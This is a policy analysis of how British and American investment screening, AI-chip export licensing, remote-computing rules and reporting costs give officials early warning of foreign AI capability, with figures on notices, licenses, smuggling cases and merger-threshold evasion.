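The laboratory can also license its models, sell its research or let a foreign company hire its staff. The mandatory rule covers only the purchase of companies, so it doesn't apply to a sale or license of technology, which counts as an asset deal. Yet asset deals accounted for 24 of the 37 voluntary notices that officials called in from January 2022 through March 2024, including all 18 linked to university research. The first deal the government blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a license that would have given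 a Beijing company vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

Companies don't have to give notice when they train a larger model or rent the chips to do it. The July 2025 proposals would require notice from the buyer of any data center run by a third party, which would help officials see who owns the computing power, but not who is using it. A foreign company can also open a laboratory in London without buying an existing company, as OpenAI did in 2023.

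Officials monitor the market for unreported deals, and by March 2024 this had led them to call in 14, nine of them for assets. None of the 14 involved AI, which could mean that AI investors were filing reliably or that unreported AI deals were harder to find. In its 2024 review, the government acknowledges that its data can't include deals officials never heard about.

### When CFIUS requires a filing

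CFIUS, the American committee on foreign investment, collects fewer filings and has no AI category, but it has put more effort into finding unreported deals. Filing is usually voluntary. The main exception is for *critical technologies*, a category built mainly on export-control lists. A foreign investor must file at least 30 days before closing if the US company makes, designs or tests an item that would need an export license to reach that investor, and if the investment brings control, a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions. Filing is also mandatory for some investors in which a foreign government has a large stake.

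If a Chinese fund buys 6 percent of a Texas company that designs advanced AI chips and gets a board seat, it has to file with the US government, because it would need a license to receive the designs. A Canadian fund would usually not have to file. The British rule does not cover a stake that small, so the American rule can identify a company at a much earlier stage. The American rule works better for chips than for models, because most AI software can be exported without a license, and a laboratory that trains models on rented chips may own nothing on the export control lists.

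The investor can send either a full notice or a *declaration*, a shorter form that CFIUS assesses within 30 days. The committee's annual reports to Congress give the number of each and cover the work of a Treasury team that looks for non-notified deals.

| Year | Declarations | Full notices | Non-notified deals examined | Filings requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 126 | 187 | 117 | 17 |
| 2021 | 164 | 272 | 135 | 8 |
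| 2022 | 154 | 286 | 84 | 11 |
| 2023 | 109 | 233 | 60 | 13 |
| 2024 | 116 | 209 | 98 | 12 |

The reports sort notices by ordinary industry code, so they don't show how many concerned AI. The totals also count a few deals twice because some companies withdraw a notice and file it again.

### The search for non-notified deals

The team finds deals through referrals from other agencies, tips from the public, press reports, commercial databases and notifications from Congress. Over the five years it examined 494 deals, and the committee requested a filing for 61, or about one in eight. The reports' definition of an examined deal has varied slightly from year to year, so the number of requests is more reliable. In 2024 the committee opened formal inquiries into 76 of the 98 deals.

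Requests ran at about one a month throughout, whether the team examined 60 deals or 135. This may be because the number of worrying deals is fairly steady or because the staff can pursue only about a dozen a year, and the data don't show which.

Officials can find a deal and still act late. HieFo bought EMCORE's chip business in April 2024, and the order to sell it came about 20 months later. A delay like that is harmful but tolerable for a forced sale, but it makes for poor early warning because a company can train several generations of models in 20 months.

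Investors who fail to make a mandatory filing risk a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The committee has rarely fined anyone. US Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* reports two penalties from 1975 through 2022 and describes seven more from 2023 and 2024. Eight of the nine were for breaking agreements, conditions or orders, one was for forged documents and other false statements, and none was for failing to file. In at least one case of a late mandatory declaration, officials sent a letter finding a violation instead of imposing a fine, because it was a first offense and had done no harm.

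The committee can also require a company that broke the rules to file notices of its future deals for up to five years. This remedy would suit early warning well because officials would already know that the company was worth watching.

### What the two screens measure

In the early period, Britain's broad AI category produced some 95 notices a year, about five of which led to a full review. The CFIUS figures show part of what a filing system misses. In 2024 the committee received 325 filings and requested filings for 12 deals that companies had not reported, or about four for every hundred filings received. Those 12 were not necessarily violations, because many of the deals that CFIUS reviews carry no duty to file.

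Late applications are a rough British equivalent. They made up 5.5 percent of mandatory and late notices in the year to March 2025 and 3.6 percent the year after. Both countries' figures are minimums. The COINS Act's search for unreported outbound deals will also find only some of them, and it will be harder because the companies are in China.

CFIUS covers foreign investment in the United States, while the British unit covers both foreign and domestic purchases of control over businesses active in Britain. Neither can detect AI capability forming abroad. A Chinese laboratory that raises money from a Chinese state fund files nothing in London or Washington, however large its models become. It would appear in the records only if it tried to buy into a British or American company, and by then it would already have the money to do so.

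## What do export licenses and shipment notices show about AI chips?

Even a state-funded Chinese laboratory needs chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. BIS, the agency that licenses sensitive exports, sees part of that trade. Its most detailed source is the license application. Its other sources are advance notices for certain chips, the export declarations that accompany shipments, and reports that particular rules require from chip makers, packagers and exporters.

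### The license application

An exporter that needs a license applies through BIS's online system, listing the item, quantity, value, buyer, any intermediaries, end user and planned use. BIS may refer the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the think tank CSIS. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and sometimes to a second one. The exporter may not ship until BIS approves.

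Some applications for China contain much more. Since January 2026, BIS has judged license applications for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2024, case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the limit by *total processing performance* (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The chip must stay below 21,000 TPP, and its memory must also stay below a speed limit. To get this treatment, the exporter has to provide:

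- the number of units it has shipped to US customers, because shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of that number;
- the chip's detailed specifications, which an independent American laboratory must confirm before export;
- the buyer's security measures and its procedures for screening its own customers;
- a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The list of remote users is the most promising item for early warning, because a young lab usually rents chips before it buys any. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou rents 500 H200s from a large Chinese cloud company. The Treasury never hears of the start-up because it has no American investors, but the cloud company's American supplier could give the start-up's name to BIS. The supplier draws up the list when it applies for a license, though, so a customer that signs up six months later would be missing.

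BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because exporters are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. By the same reasoning, officials learn less about who wants the chips under a presumption of denial, because exporters who expect a refusal don't apply. The Treasury's proposed ban on AI investments would have a similar effect on the notices it receives.

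### A notice that is almost a license

In October 2023 BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for chips that fall just short of its strictest controls. An exporter that uses it to ship to China, or to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere, needs no license, but BIS regulations require it to notify the agency at least 25 days before the shipment. The notice lists the chip's performance, the parties, and the shipment's volume and value, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024).

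This notice is export law's closest equivalent to the Treasury's outbound investment notice, but exporters file it before the deal rather than 30 days after. *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) warns them not to expect routine approval when the 25 days run out, because BIS intends to review each transaction. In practice, the duty to notify is therefore close to a requirement to ask permission.

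There seems to be no public count of NAC notices. BIS's *License exceptions* tells exporters to file them as an "Export License Application" and to enter "NAC" in a box for special purposes. BIS could therefore count them easily, but outsiders can't tell whether its published totals of applications include them.

The exception also missed Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. The H20 fell below the thresholds for both a license and a notice, so BIS received no applications or notices for the roughly one million that analysts thought Chinese companies bought in 2024. BIS began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, and its *Annual Report to Congress* lists that among the year's achievements.

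### The export declaration

Exporters generally file an electronic declaration for goods leaving the United States that are worth more than $2,500 or need a license. It lists the parties, the destination, the product code, the quantity, the value and the license or exception that allows the shipment. The goods can then leave unless an officer stops them. In March 2024 the Census Bureau added a code for NAC shipments, so officials can compare what an exporter said it would send with what it later declared.

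Export declarations are of limited use for tracking AI chips because they cover only goods leaving the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and many servers are also assembled abroad. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may need an American license, but its seller files no American export declaration. The January 2026 rule happens to solve this for H200s bound for China, because an American laboratory must first test them in the United States.

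The public sees only monthly trade totals by country and product code, and the codes put AI chips together with many other processors.

### Reports from factories, packagers and exporters

BIS has also begun to collect reports from companies in the middle of the supply chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) improved reporting on newer customers who might divert chips from *front-end fabricators*, the factories that print circuits on silicon. These reports can reach BIS earlier in a chip's life than any other information, because a design company has to find a factory months before it has a chip to sell.

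Another reporting duty covers the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. Certain suppliers may send some of it directly to a packaging site without a license. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that these suppliers must file a report if a warning sign appears and nobody resolves it within 60 days. A rule like this produces few useless notices, but officials depend on companies to report their own suspicions.

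### The rules after the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to almost any country. Exceptions would have let companies in 18 allied countries buy the chips freely and allowed small amounts for most other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* also describes advance approval of trusted data-center operators. More than 120 countries would have faced caps on the computing power they could import, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that favors the repeal. The rule also put the trained parameters, or *weights*, of some advanced closed models under export control.

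BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule, and formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. The agency thought the rule would have "suffocated the global AI industry and alienated American partners and allies". The rule would have been by far the largest source of information on where AI computing power was building up, though a great many filings would have been about data centers in countries that nobody worries about. Because BIS never enforced it, no one knows how useful the filings would have been.

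The rule that repealed it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports the sales. Gayed writes that these reports are monthly and started on December 1, 2026. They should give officials a good map of American cloud companies' data centers in the five countries, but not of the customers who use them.

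The new rule restores an older license requirement for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In 2025, the United States also made technology agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with security conditions on chip exports.

| Destination or buyer | What the exporter owes | Permission or report? |
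|---|---|---|
| China, most powerful chips | License, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Permission |
| China, H200 and similar or weaker chips that meet the conditions | License, judged case by case | Permission |
| China, some weaker chips under NAC | Notice 25 days before shipment | Report, but BIS reviews it |
| Chinese-owned companies outside China | License, which BIS normally presumes it will refuse | Permission |
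| Gulf states | License | Permission |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License, judged case by case | Permission |
| American-owned buyers in those five countries | Monthly report | Report |
| Any data center that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing | License, judged case by case | Permission |

Most of the duties require exporters to apply for permission. An application gives BIS more information than a notice because an exporter who wants approval has a reason to answer follow-up questions. But once BIS decides that a destination is safe and drops the license requirement, the applications stop. In the five newly licensed countries, the exemption for American buyers keeps some reporting in place, and it would be worth copying elsewhere.

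### What the numbers look like

BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023 and approved 85 percent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). In calendar 2025 it processed about 30,500. Average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. The agency points out that this is well within the law's 90-day benchmark, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed it down.

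Chip exporters seem to wait longer. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to association figures cited by Transport Topics. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade group, some companies had applications pending for one to two years. For early warning alone, a slow license isn't a problem, because officials have the application for two months before anything ships.

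The totals cover everything BIS licenses, from machine tools to chemicals, and the agency doesn't publish the share for AI chips. The 100 extra applications expected under the H200 rule would be about 0.3 percent of the 2025 total. A 2025 law requires BIS to report annually on certain license applications (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), but export law generally keeps the details of individual licenses confidential.

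The number of AI chips BIS has licensed is public only where somebody has announced or leaked it. For the Gulf, the Commerce Department said in November 2025 that it had authorized the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. For China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that by May 2026 the department had cleared around ten companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By July, it had also cleared a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms. *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, an article from the minor outlet Blockport, gives a limit of 75,000 chips per company. If that is right, the first ten or so licenses allowed up to about 750,000 chips in total.

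Very few of those chips had arrived. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official testified in February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". One reason, according to Blockport, is that the American licenses allow Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government told the same companies to use them only abroad.

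An official who counted licensed chips as delivered would have greatly overestimated China's computing power. An H200 is about as fast as the older H100, so 75,000 of them running at 40 percent of peak speed would take about four days to pass 10^25 operations, the Treasury's current threshold for banning investments in general AI developers. A license of that size is a useful sign of how much a company wants to grow, but only export declarations or the buyers can confirm that it received the chips.

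Congress has had trouble getting the same figures. In May 2026 Senator Chris Coons asked Commerce how many H200s it had licensed and how many had shipped (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). By July the department had given lawmakers a list of buyers in confidence.

License data is more useful for measuring known AI developers than for finding new ones, because a company that can pay for tens of thousands of chips is rarely obscure. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, whose names became public, were among the world's best-known technology companies long before they applied.

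### How many chips reached China anyway

Estimates of how many AI chips reached China without permission vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers had only limited, scattered public evidence.

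In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals. A server with eight H100s costs very roughly $300,000, so $1 billion would buy about 27,000 chips, or a little over 100,000 a year at that rate. That annual figure is close to the think tank's median, though the two estimates cover different periods and the newspaper's figure is a minimum.

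A newer estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis is much larger. The firm says its data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips that use more power. This estimate covers a longer period than the earlier ones, but it is consistent with them only if the flow of chips into China grew steeply in 2025 and 2026 or if the earlier figures were too low. The figure is hard for outsiders to check because SemiAnalysis uses its own commercial data.

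If SemiAnalysis is even half right, far more American AI chips have entered China without licenses than with them under the H200 rule. Filings can't show how many, because no one files an accurate application for a sale that BIS would refuse. But officials could still use filings to estimate roughly how many chips exporters declared for a country, then compare that with how many inspectors find running there.

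In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after delivery and 54 before. These checks cover every kind of sensitive export, so the number that concerned AI chips must be much smaller.

### How the main cases came to light

| Case | Size | What is public about its discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer; TSMC stopped supplying it in 2024 | Undisclosed number of chips | Analysts took apart a Huawei product and found a part that TSMC had made |
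| Three men charged in Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | An anonymous tip |
| ALX Solutions, California; two people charged in August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Export records helped build the case; its origin isn't clear |
| Three people charged over Super Micro servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | BIS helped lead the investigation; its origin isn't clear |

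In the two cases with a known starting point, the first clue came from outside the filing system. The Canadian firm TechInsights found TSMC's chip inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC then told the American government. BIS tightened its rules for factories a few months later. In the ALX case, declarations became useful once investigators suspected the company, because they could then examine its records of more than 20 shipments.

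BIS describes the Super Micro case as the largest chip-smuggling prosecution so far. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, or roughly 6 percent of the million implied by the SemiAnalysis figure. The defendants have not been convicted, and the server price is approximate. But if the SemiAnalysis figure is anywhere near correct, prosecutors have charged people over a small part of the total.

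Another investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Members of Congress have requested records and are asking whether officials mishandled the inquiry (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*). If the reported total is right, Megaspeed was a large enough buyer for officials to notice.

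### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country without anyone applying for a license. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The export paperwork for chips sent to Malaysia could have been complete and correct without showing that a laboratory in Beijing was training models on them.

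The new rule requires a license when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centers count as one. If a data center starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator has to get the license. Data centers that already served them have until February 17, 2027.

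The threshold is low enough to be useful. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about four days to pass 10^23 operations, the level at which the Treasury's current notice requirement for general AI developers begins. They would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25. A Chinese laboratory that stayed under the limit could therefore train a respectable model without appearing in any filing, but it could hardly compete with the leading laboratories.

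Data centers that use the chips only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of shops and social media companies, need no license if they meet reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Requiring a report instead of a license seems sensible here, but officials would also want to check how the chips are used, because chips that rank videos can train other models.

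The first reactions to the rule suggest that it affects a lot of computing. SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out, and it expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home. The rule gives American officials the power to license this work, but they could know less about it if it moves to China.

### Resale and Chinese-made chips

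A license application describes the buyer at one moment. If the buyer later sells the chips to someone else in the same country, the sale may need a new license, but only an honest seller will apply. To find the other sales, BIS depends on its inspectors, tips, or other governments. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. These permits record onward shipments, which American filings are most likely to miss. EconoTimes reports that Malaysia was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had left lawfully.

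Companies also disagreed about who had to apply. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license for advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. Some exporters apparently thought that the 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule had suspended this requirement too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified on May 31, 2026, that it still applied. The guidance followed questions, described by Quartz (2026), about whether Chinese companies' Malaysian units had bought high-end processors. Any unlicensed sales in the meantime would have left a gap in BIS's records, even if nobody meant to break the law.

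Chips that Chinese companies design and make at home, such as Huawei's Ascend processors, need no American license to reach a Chinese laboratory. BIS can see some of the inputs, because it requires licenses for American equipment going to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China and controls those factories' capacity and technology level. Chinese-owned factories are harder to follow this way. Under President Biden, BIS granted more than 2,100 licenses to companies on its blacklist, the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but it granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. Tighter controls may well have slowed these companies down, but they have also left BIS with fewer records of what the companies are buying.

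### Two proposals to ask developers and cloud companies

The Biden administration proposed two rules that would have collected information about computing power directly.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do. The companies' foreign resellers would have had to identify their customers too. The cloud companies would also have had to tell the department, generally within 15 days, when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This was probably the best early-warning design any American agency has put forward, because the report would have named the developer and arrived during or soon after the training run. The rule wouldn't have covered foreign cloud companies that had bought their own chips.

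Industry groups objected that the checks would be expensive and would drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. Some customers would surely have left, and those with something to hide would have had the most reason to go. The Commerce Department took comments until the end of April 2024 and never issued a final rule.

In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring developers in the United States to report quarterly if they planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. BIS would then have asked about the company's security, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests.

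A report on plans gives more lead time than any deal notice can. Such reports would also have been very precise, because BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. But nearly all of them would have been American companies that officials already knew well. A laboratory in China or France would have had no duty to file unless it trained in the United States.

The September proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry, and on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. The European Union has since begun requiring notices based on training compute under its AI Act.

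The November 2026 rule replaces part of the cloud proposal, requiring a license instead of a report, but only for customers from China and the other embargoed countries. BIS probably won't learn that a start-up in India has rented 5,000 advanced chips from a data center in Singapore unless the data center's supplier happened to name the start-up in a license application.

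## What does reporting cost firms, and how do they respond?

When the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies check and report on some of their foreign customers, the industry objected that this would be expensive. Firms raise the same objection to almost every notification rule. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires American agencies to estimate how long a form will take to complete, and their estimates run from three minutes for an export declaration to 105 hours for one side's merger filing.

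The cost of reporting affects early warning because it changes which deals firms make and report. Some firms restructure deals to avoid filing, some may file more than the law requires, and some may abandon the deal. Officials then receive different notices from those they expected when they wrote the rule.

### The official estimates

In its 2024 rule, the Treasury Department estimated that an outbound investment notice would take an investor 60 to 100 hours. That includes 10 hours to understand the rule, up to 40 to investigate the Chinese company and keep records, and 50 to prepare and submit the notice. At the hourly rates it assumed, the work would cost between $13,260 and $29,000.

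The FTC's average for a merger filing was 37 hours on the older form and 105 hours on the longer 2025 form, which a court later threw out (Holland & Knight, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Dealmakers Face a Time-Consuming Filing Burden Under New Rules* reports that the FTC expected the longer form to add only about 10 hours for deals such as open-market share purchases, but 121 hours when the buyer competed with the target or traded with it.

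Mondaq's *HSR in Flux* puts the extra cost of the 2025 form at nearly $40,000 per filing, which implies that the FTC valued an hour of this work at about $590. At that rate, a filing costs about $22,000 on the older form and just over $60,000 on the 2025 form. Each side of the deal bears that cost, in addition to the government's fee.

Export filings appear much less burdensome. BIS has long estimated that a license application takes about half an hour and an export declaration three minutes. These figures are averages across all exports and cover little more than filling in the form. An exporter of AI chips also has to classify the chip, check the buyer and, for an H200 bound for China, pay a laboratory to test the chip.

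The table's costs for the last three filings are the official times multiplied by the Treasury's lowest hourly rate and the FTC's rate. The last row covers a survey that the Commerce Department uses for economic statistics. PolicyRisk's *95 Hours of Paperwork* reports that about 3,000 American companies with foreign affiliates must complete it.

| Filing | Official time | Cost of that time | Government fee |
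|---|---|---|---|
| OISP notice | 60–100 hours | $13,260–$29,000 | None |
| HSR filing, older form | 37 hours per side | About $22,000 per side | $35,000–$2.46 million per deal |
| HSR filing, 2025 form | 105 hours per side | Just over $60,000 per side | Same |
| BIS license application | About half an hour | $110–$295 | None |
| Export declaration | About three minutes | $11–$30 | None |
| Annual survey of US investment abroad | 95 hours a year | $21,000–$56,000 | None |

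Britain charges no fee for a notice under its National Security and Investment Act. Before the act passed, the government expected 1,000 to 1,830 notices a year, and the latest total, 1,324, is within that range. The main burden on a British buyer is probably delay, because it can't close a deal until officials clear it.

### How good are the numbers?

The FTC based its estimate on the experience of agency lawyers who had prepared filings in private practice. Lawyers still in private practice thought the estimate was too low. Business Law Today's *FTC Issues Final Rule Overhauling and Increasing the Burden of HSR Filings* predicted that companies would need two weeks or more to prepare a filing.

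The longer form's total cost mattered in court. American Action Forum's *FTC Finalizes a Smaller Merger Tax, but a Tax Nonetheless* puts it at $139.3 million a year, based on the FTC's own figures. The FTC argued that the alternatives, voluntary disclosure and second requests, were also extremely costly, and cited an American Bar Association estimate of $4.3 million per second request. According to Reed Smith, the judge replied that the FTC hadn't explained why imposing costs on a few companies was worse than imposing them on all. His objection looks strong on these numbers. The agencies issued second requests in 41 deals in fiscal 2025, which would cost about $176 million at that price. The longer form would have had to prevent about 32 of those requests to pay for itself, unless it also helped officials catch harmful mergers they would otherwise have missed.

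The Treasury had less data for its estimate, because nobody had ever filed an outbound notice. PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, listed about 318 deals by 180 American investors in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies from 2021 through 2023, or 106 a year. Since the database misses some deals, the Treasury tripled the annual figure to 318 and assumed that every deal would require a notice, which it acknowledged was a theoretical maximum. It estimated that the notices would take 31,800 hours a year, at a cost of $4.2 million to $9.2 million.

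The hourly rates are the weakest part of this calculation. For its low estimate, the Treasury tripled the average wages of American lawyers and managers, which gave $221 an hour. For its high estimate, it averaged the manager's rate with the average billing rate of a Washington lawyer, $392, to get $290. Investors who buy into Chinese AI companies tend to hire large international law firms, which often charge more than $1,000 an hour. Even at the FTC's rate of $590, a notice that took 100 hours would cost $59,000, about as much as one side's filing on the 2025 merger form.

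Merging companies can spread the cost of reporting over a deal worth at least $133.9 million, but outbound investors often can't. By the Treasury's figures, a notice would have cost between 14 and 31 percent of the $92,478 that an American-controlled fund put into the robotics company Noematrix. For an investment at the $50,000 floor the Treasury proposed in October 2026, the share would be between 27 and 58 percent. The Treasury had expected the rule to affect mainly large, sophisticated institutions, but it now reports that individual investors and entrepreneurs have filed too. The proposed floor therefore seems sensible, and perhaps too low.

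The total cost to investors has been much smaller than the Treasury feared, because only about 100 notices arrived in 21 months, or about 57 a year. At $13,260 to $29,000 each, they cost investors roughly $760,000 to $1.7 million a year. The government may have spent more. The Treasury expected to pay $4 million to $8 million to build its computer systems and $2 million to $3 million to maintain them. If the maintenance figure is annual and was accurate, maintenance comes to about $35,000 to $53,000 per notice, not including the cost of reviewing it.

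### Deciding whether to file

These figures leave out most of the work on deals that turn out to need no notice. Suppose an American fund invests in ten Chinese software companies in a year and spends 20 hours on each to find out how the company uses AI, how much computing power it has used and who owns it. If nine of the deals need no notice, the fund has spent 200 hours investigating and 50 hours on the single form.

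One commenter told the Treasury Department in 2024 that investors would also keep records on deals outside the rule, in case officials later asked why they hadn't filed. The Treasury declined to count this cost because investors already investigate companies before buying shares. That is reasonable for questions about ownership and products, but less convincing for training compute, which an ordinary investor in a logistics start-up has little reason to ask about.

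To limit these costs, Congress directed the Treasury in the COINS Act to choose the least burdensome approach that achieves its aims and to avoid duplicate reporting (Counsel Stack's text). Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) also describes a process for getting confidential feedback on a planned investment. If the feedback comes quickly, it could save an investor more than a shorter form would.

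Under the proposed ban on AI investments, investors would no longer file notifications for those deals, but they would still have to find out whether each Chinese company they buy into develops AI. Jason Chipman, a WilmerHale partner, told Wiseman and Tang that the new rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk".

In 2024 the Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector regardless of use, but rejected the idea because the economic impact would be "significantly greater". Two years later it has proposed doing so, and although changes in the technology may justify the reversal, investors can fairly ask for an updated estimate of the economic impact.

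### Objections to the outbound rule

Several investors told the Treasury that its first cost estimate, $2.8 million to $6.1 million a year, was too low. They said the Treasury had counted only share purchases by investors based in the United States, while the rule also covered joint ventures and deals by foreign companies that Americans control. One commenter thought the true cost was at least ten times greater. The Treasury replied that the commenter had offered no data for that figure, but it raised its estimate of the number of deals by half, from 212 to 318.

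Other commenters wanted the Treasury to borrow definitions from export control law, which many companies already know. The Treasury refused, saying it wanted to see investments that existing rules didn't cover. Familiar definitions would have made the rule cheaper to follow, but officials would have learned about fewer companies that they didn't already regulate.

The Treasury also requires investors in notifiable companies to file twice for convertible securities, once when they buy the security and again when they convert it into shares. It considered dropping the second notice, but then officials could not have seen how often investors convert. The Treasury therefore gets better information than merger officials, who normally see only the conversion, but the second notice may add 50 hours of paperwork for the investor.

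The most difficult objection came from a commenter who argued that some investors would abandon legal investments because of the rule's real or imagined cost, and who asked the Treasury to count the lost returns. The Treasury considered these losses nominal, reasoning that an investor would have paid for the extra work if the abandoned deal had been much better than the alternative.

That reasoning holds for legal fees, but an investor may also fear a penalty for an honest mistake or unwelcome attention in Washington. It may also worry that the company will cross the compute threshold above which investment is banned, which would keep the investor out of later funding rounds. These fears depend little on how long the form takes to complete.

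### When Congress raised the merger threshold

Merger law provides the best evidence on how companies respond to a duty to report, because Congress removed that duty for thousands of deals in 2001 by raising the minimum size for an HSR filing from about $15 million to $50 million. Companies reported 4,926 deals in fiscal 2000 and 1,187 in fiscal 2002, though the end of the dot-com boom accounts for part of the fall.

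Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change as a natural experiment, comparing newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. This difference-in-differences method is meant to remove the effects of anything that affected both groups, such as a falling stock market. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies' response to weaker scrutiny.

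After 2001, officials could still learn of $30 million mergers from sources such as the trade press and customer complaints, but they investigated almost none. This suggests that an agency can't easily replace notices with market monitoring.

One weakness of the comparison, which Wollmann (2018) lists as a potential concern in his *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, is that some of the larger deals were enormous, and a merger worth billions may respond to events quite differently from one worth $30 million. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, disputes what the result means, pointing out that a rise in mergers does not show that customers paid higher prices. This matters in antitrust, but much less for early warning, where the loss is that officials didn't hear about the deals at all.

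Wollmann's later research on dialysis clinics does measure harm. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that mergers small enough to be exempt almost completely escaped enforcement, and that the quality of care fell. If companies had reported every dialysis merger from 1996 through 2017, the benefit would have been about $2 billion, 200 times the $10 million cost. The ratio is so high because dialysis markets are local, and officials who hear of a merger know what to look for and can make the buyer sell clinics. Officials who hear that a small AI laboratory has a new investor have no such standard remedy, so there is little reason to expect the same return from AI notices.

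### Priced just below the line

A threshold also gives companies a reason to keep deals below it. Without one, the number of deals should change smoothly with price. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the thresholds for antitrust review. This surplus is hard to explain unless some companies set prices to avoid filing.

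Buyers and sellers can keep a deal's official price below the reporting threshold in several ways. The buyer may make part of the payment depend on later results, which lets the two sides argue for a low value today. It may also pay the target's managers to stay on after the deal, or extend the insurance that protects the target's directors from lawsuits. All of these give the sellers something of value that barely affects the official price. Such terms were more common in deals below the threshold, and the targets of those deals tended to be private companies, whose shares have no market price to compare with the contract price.

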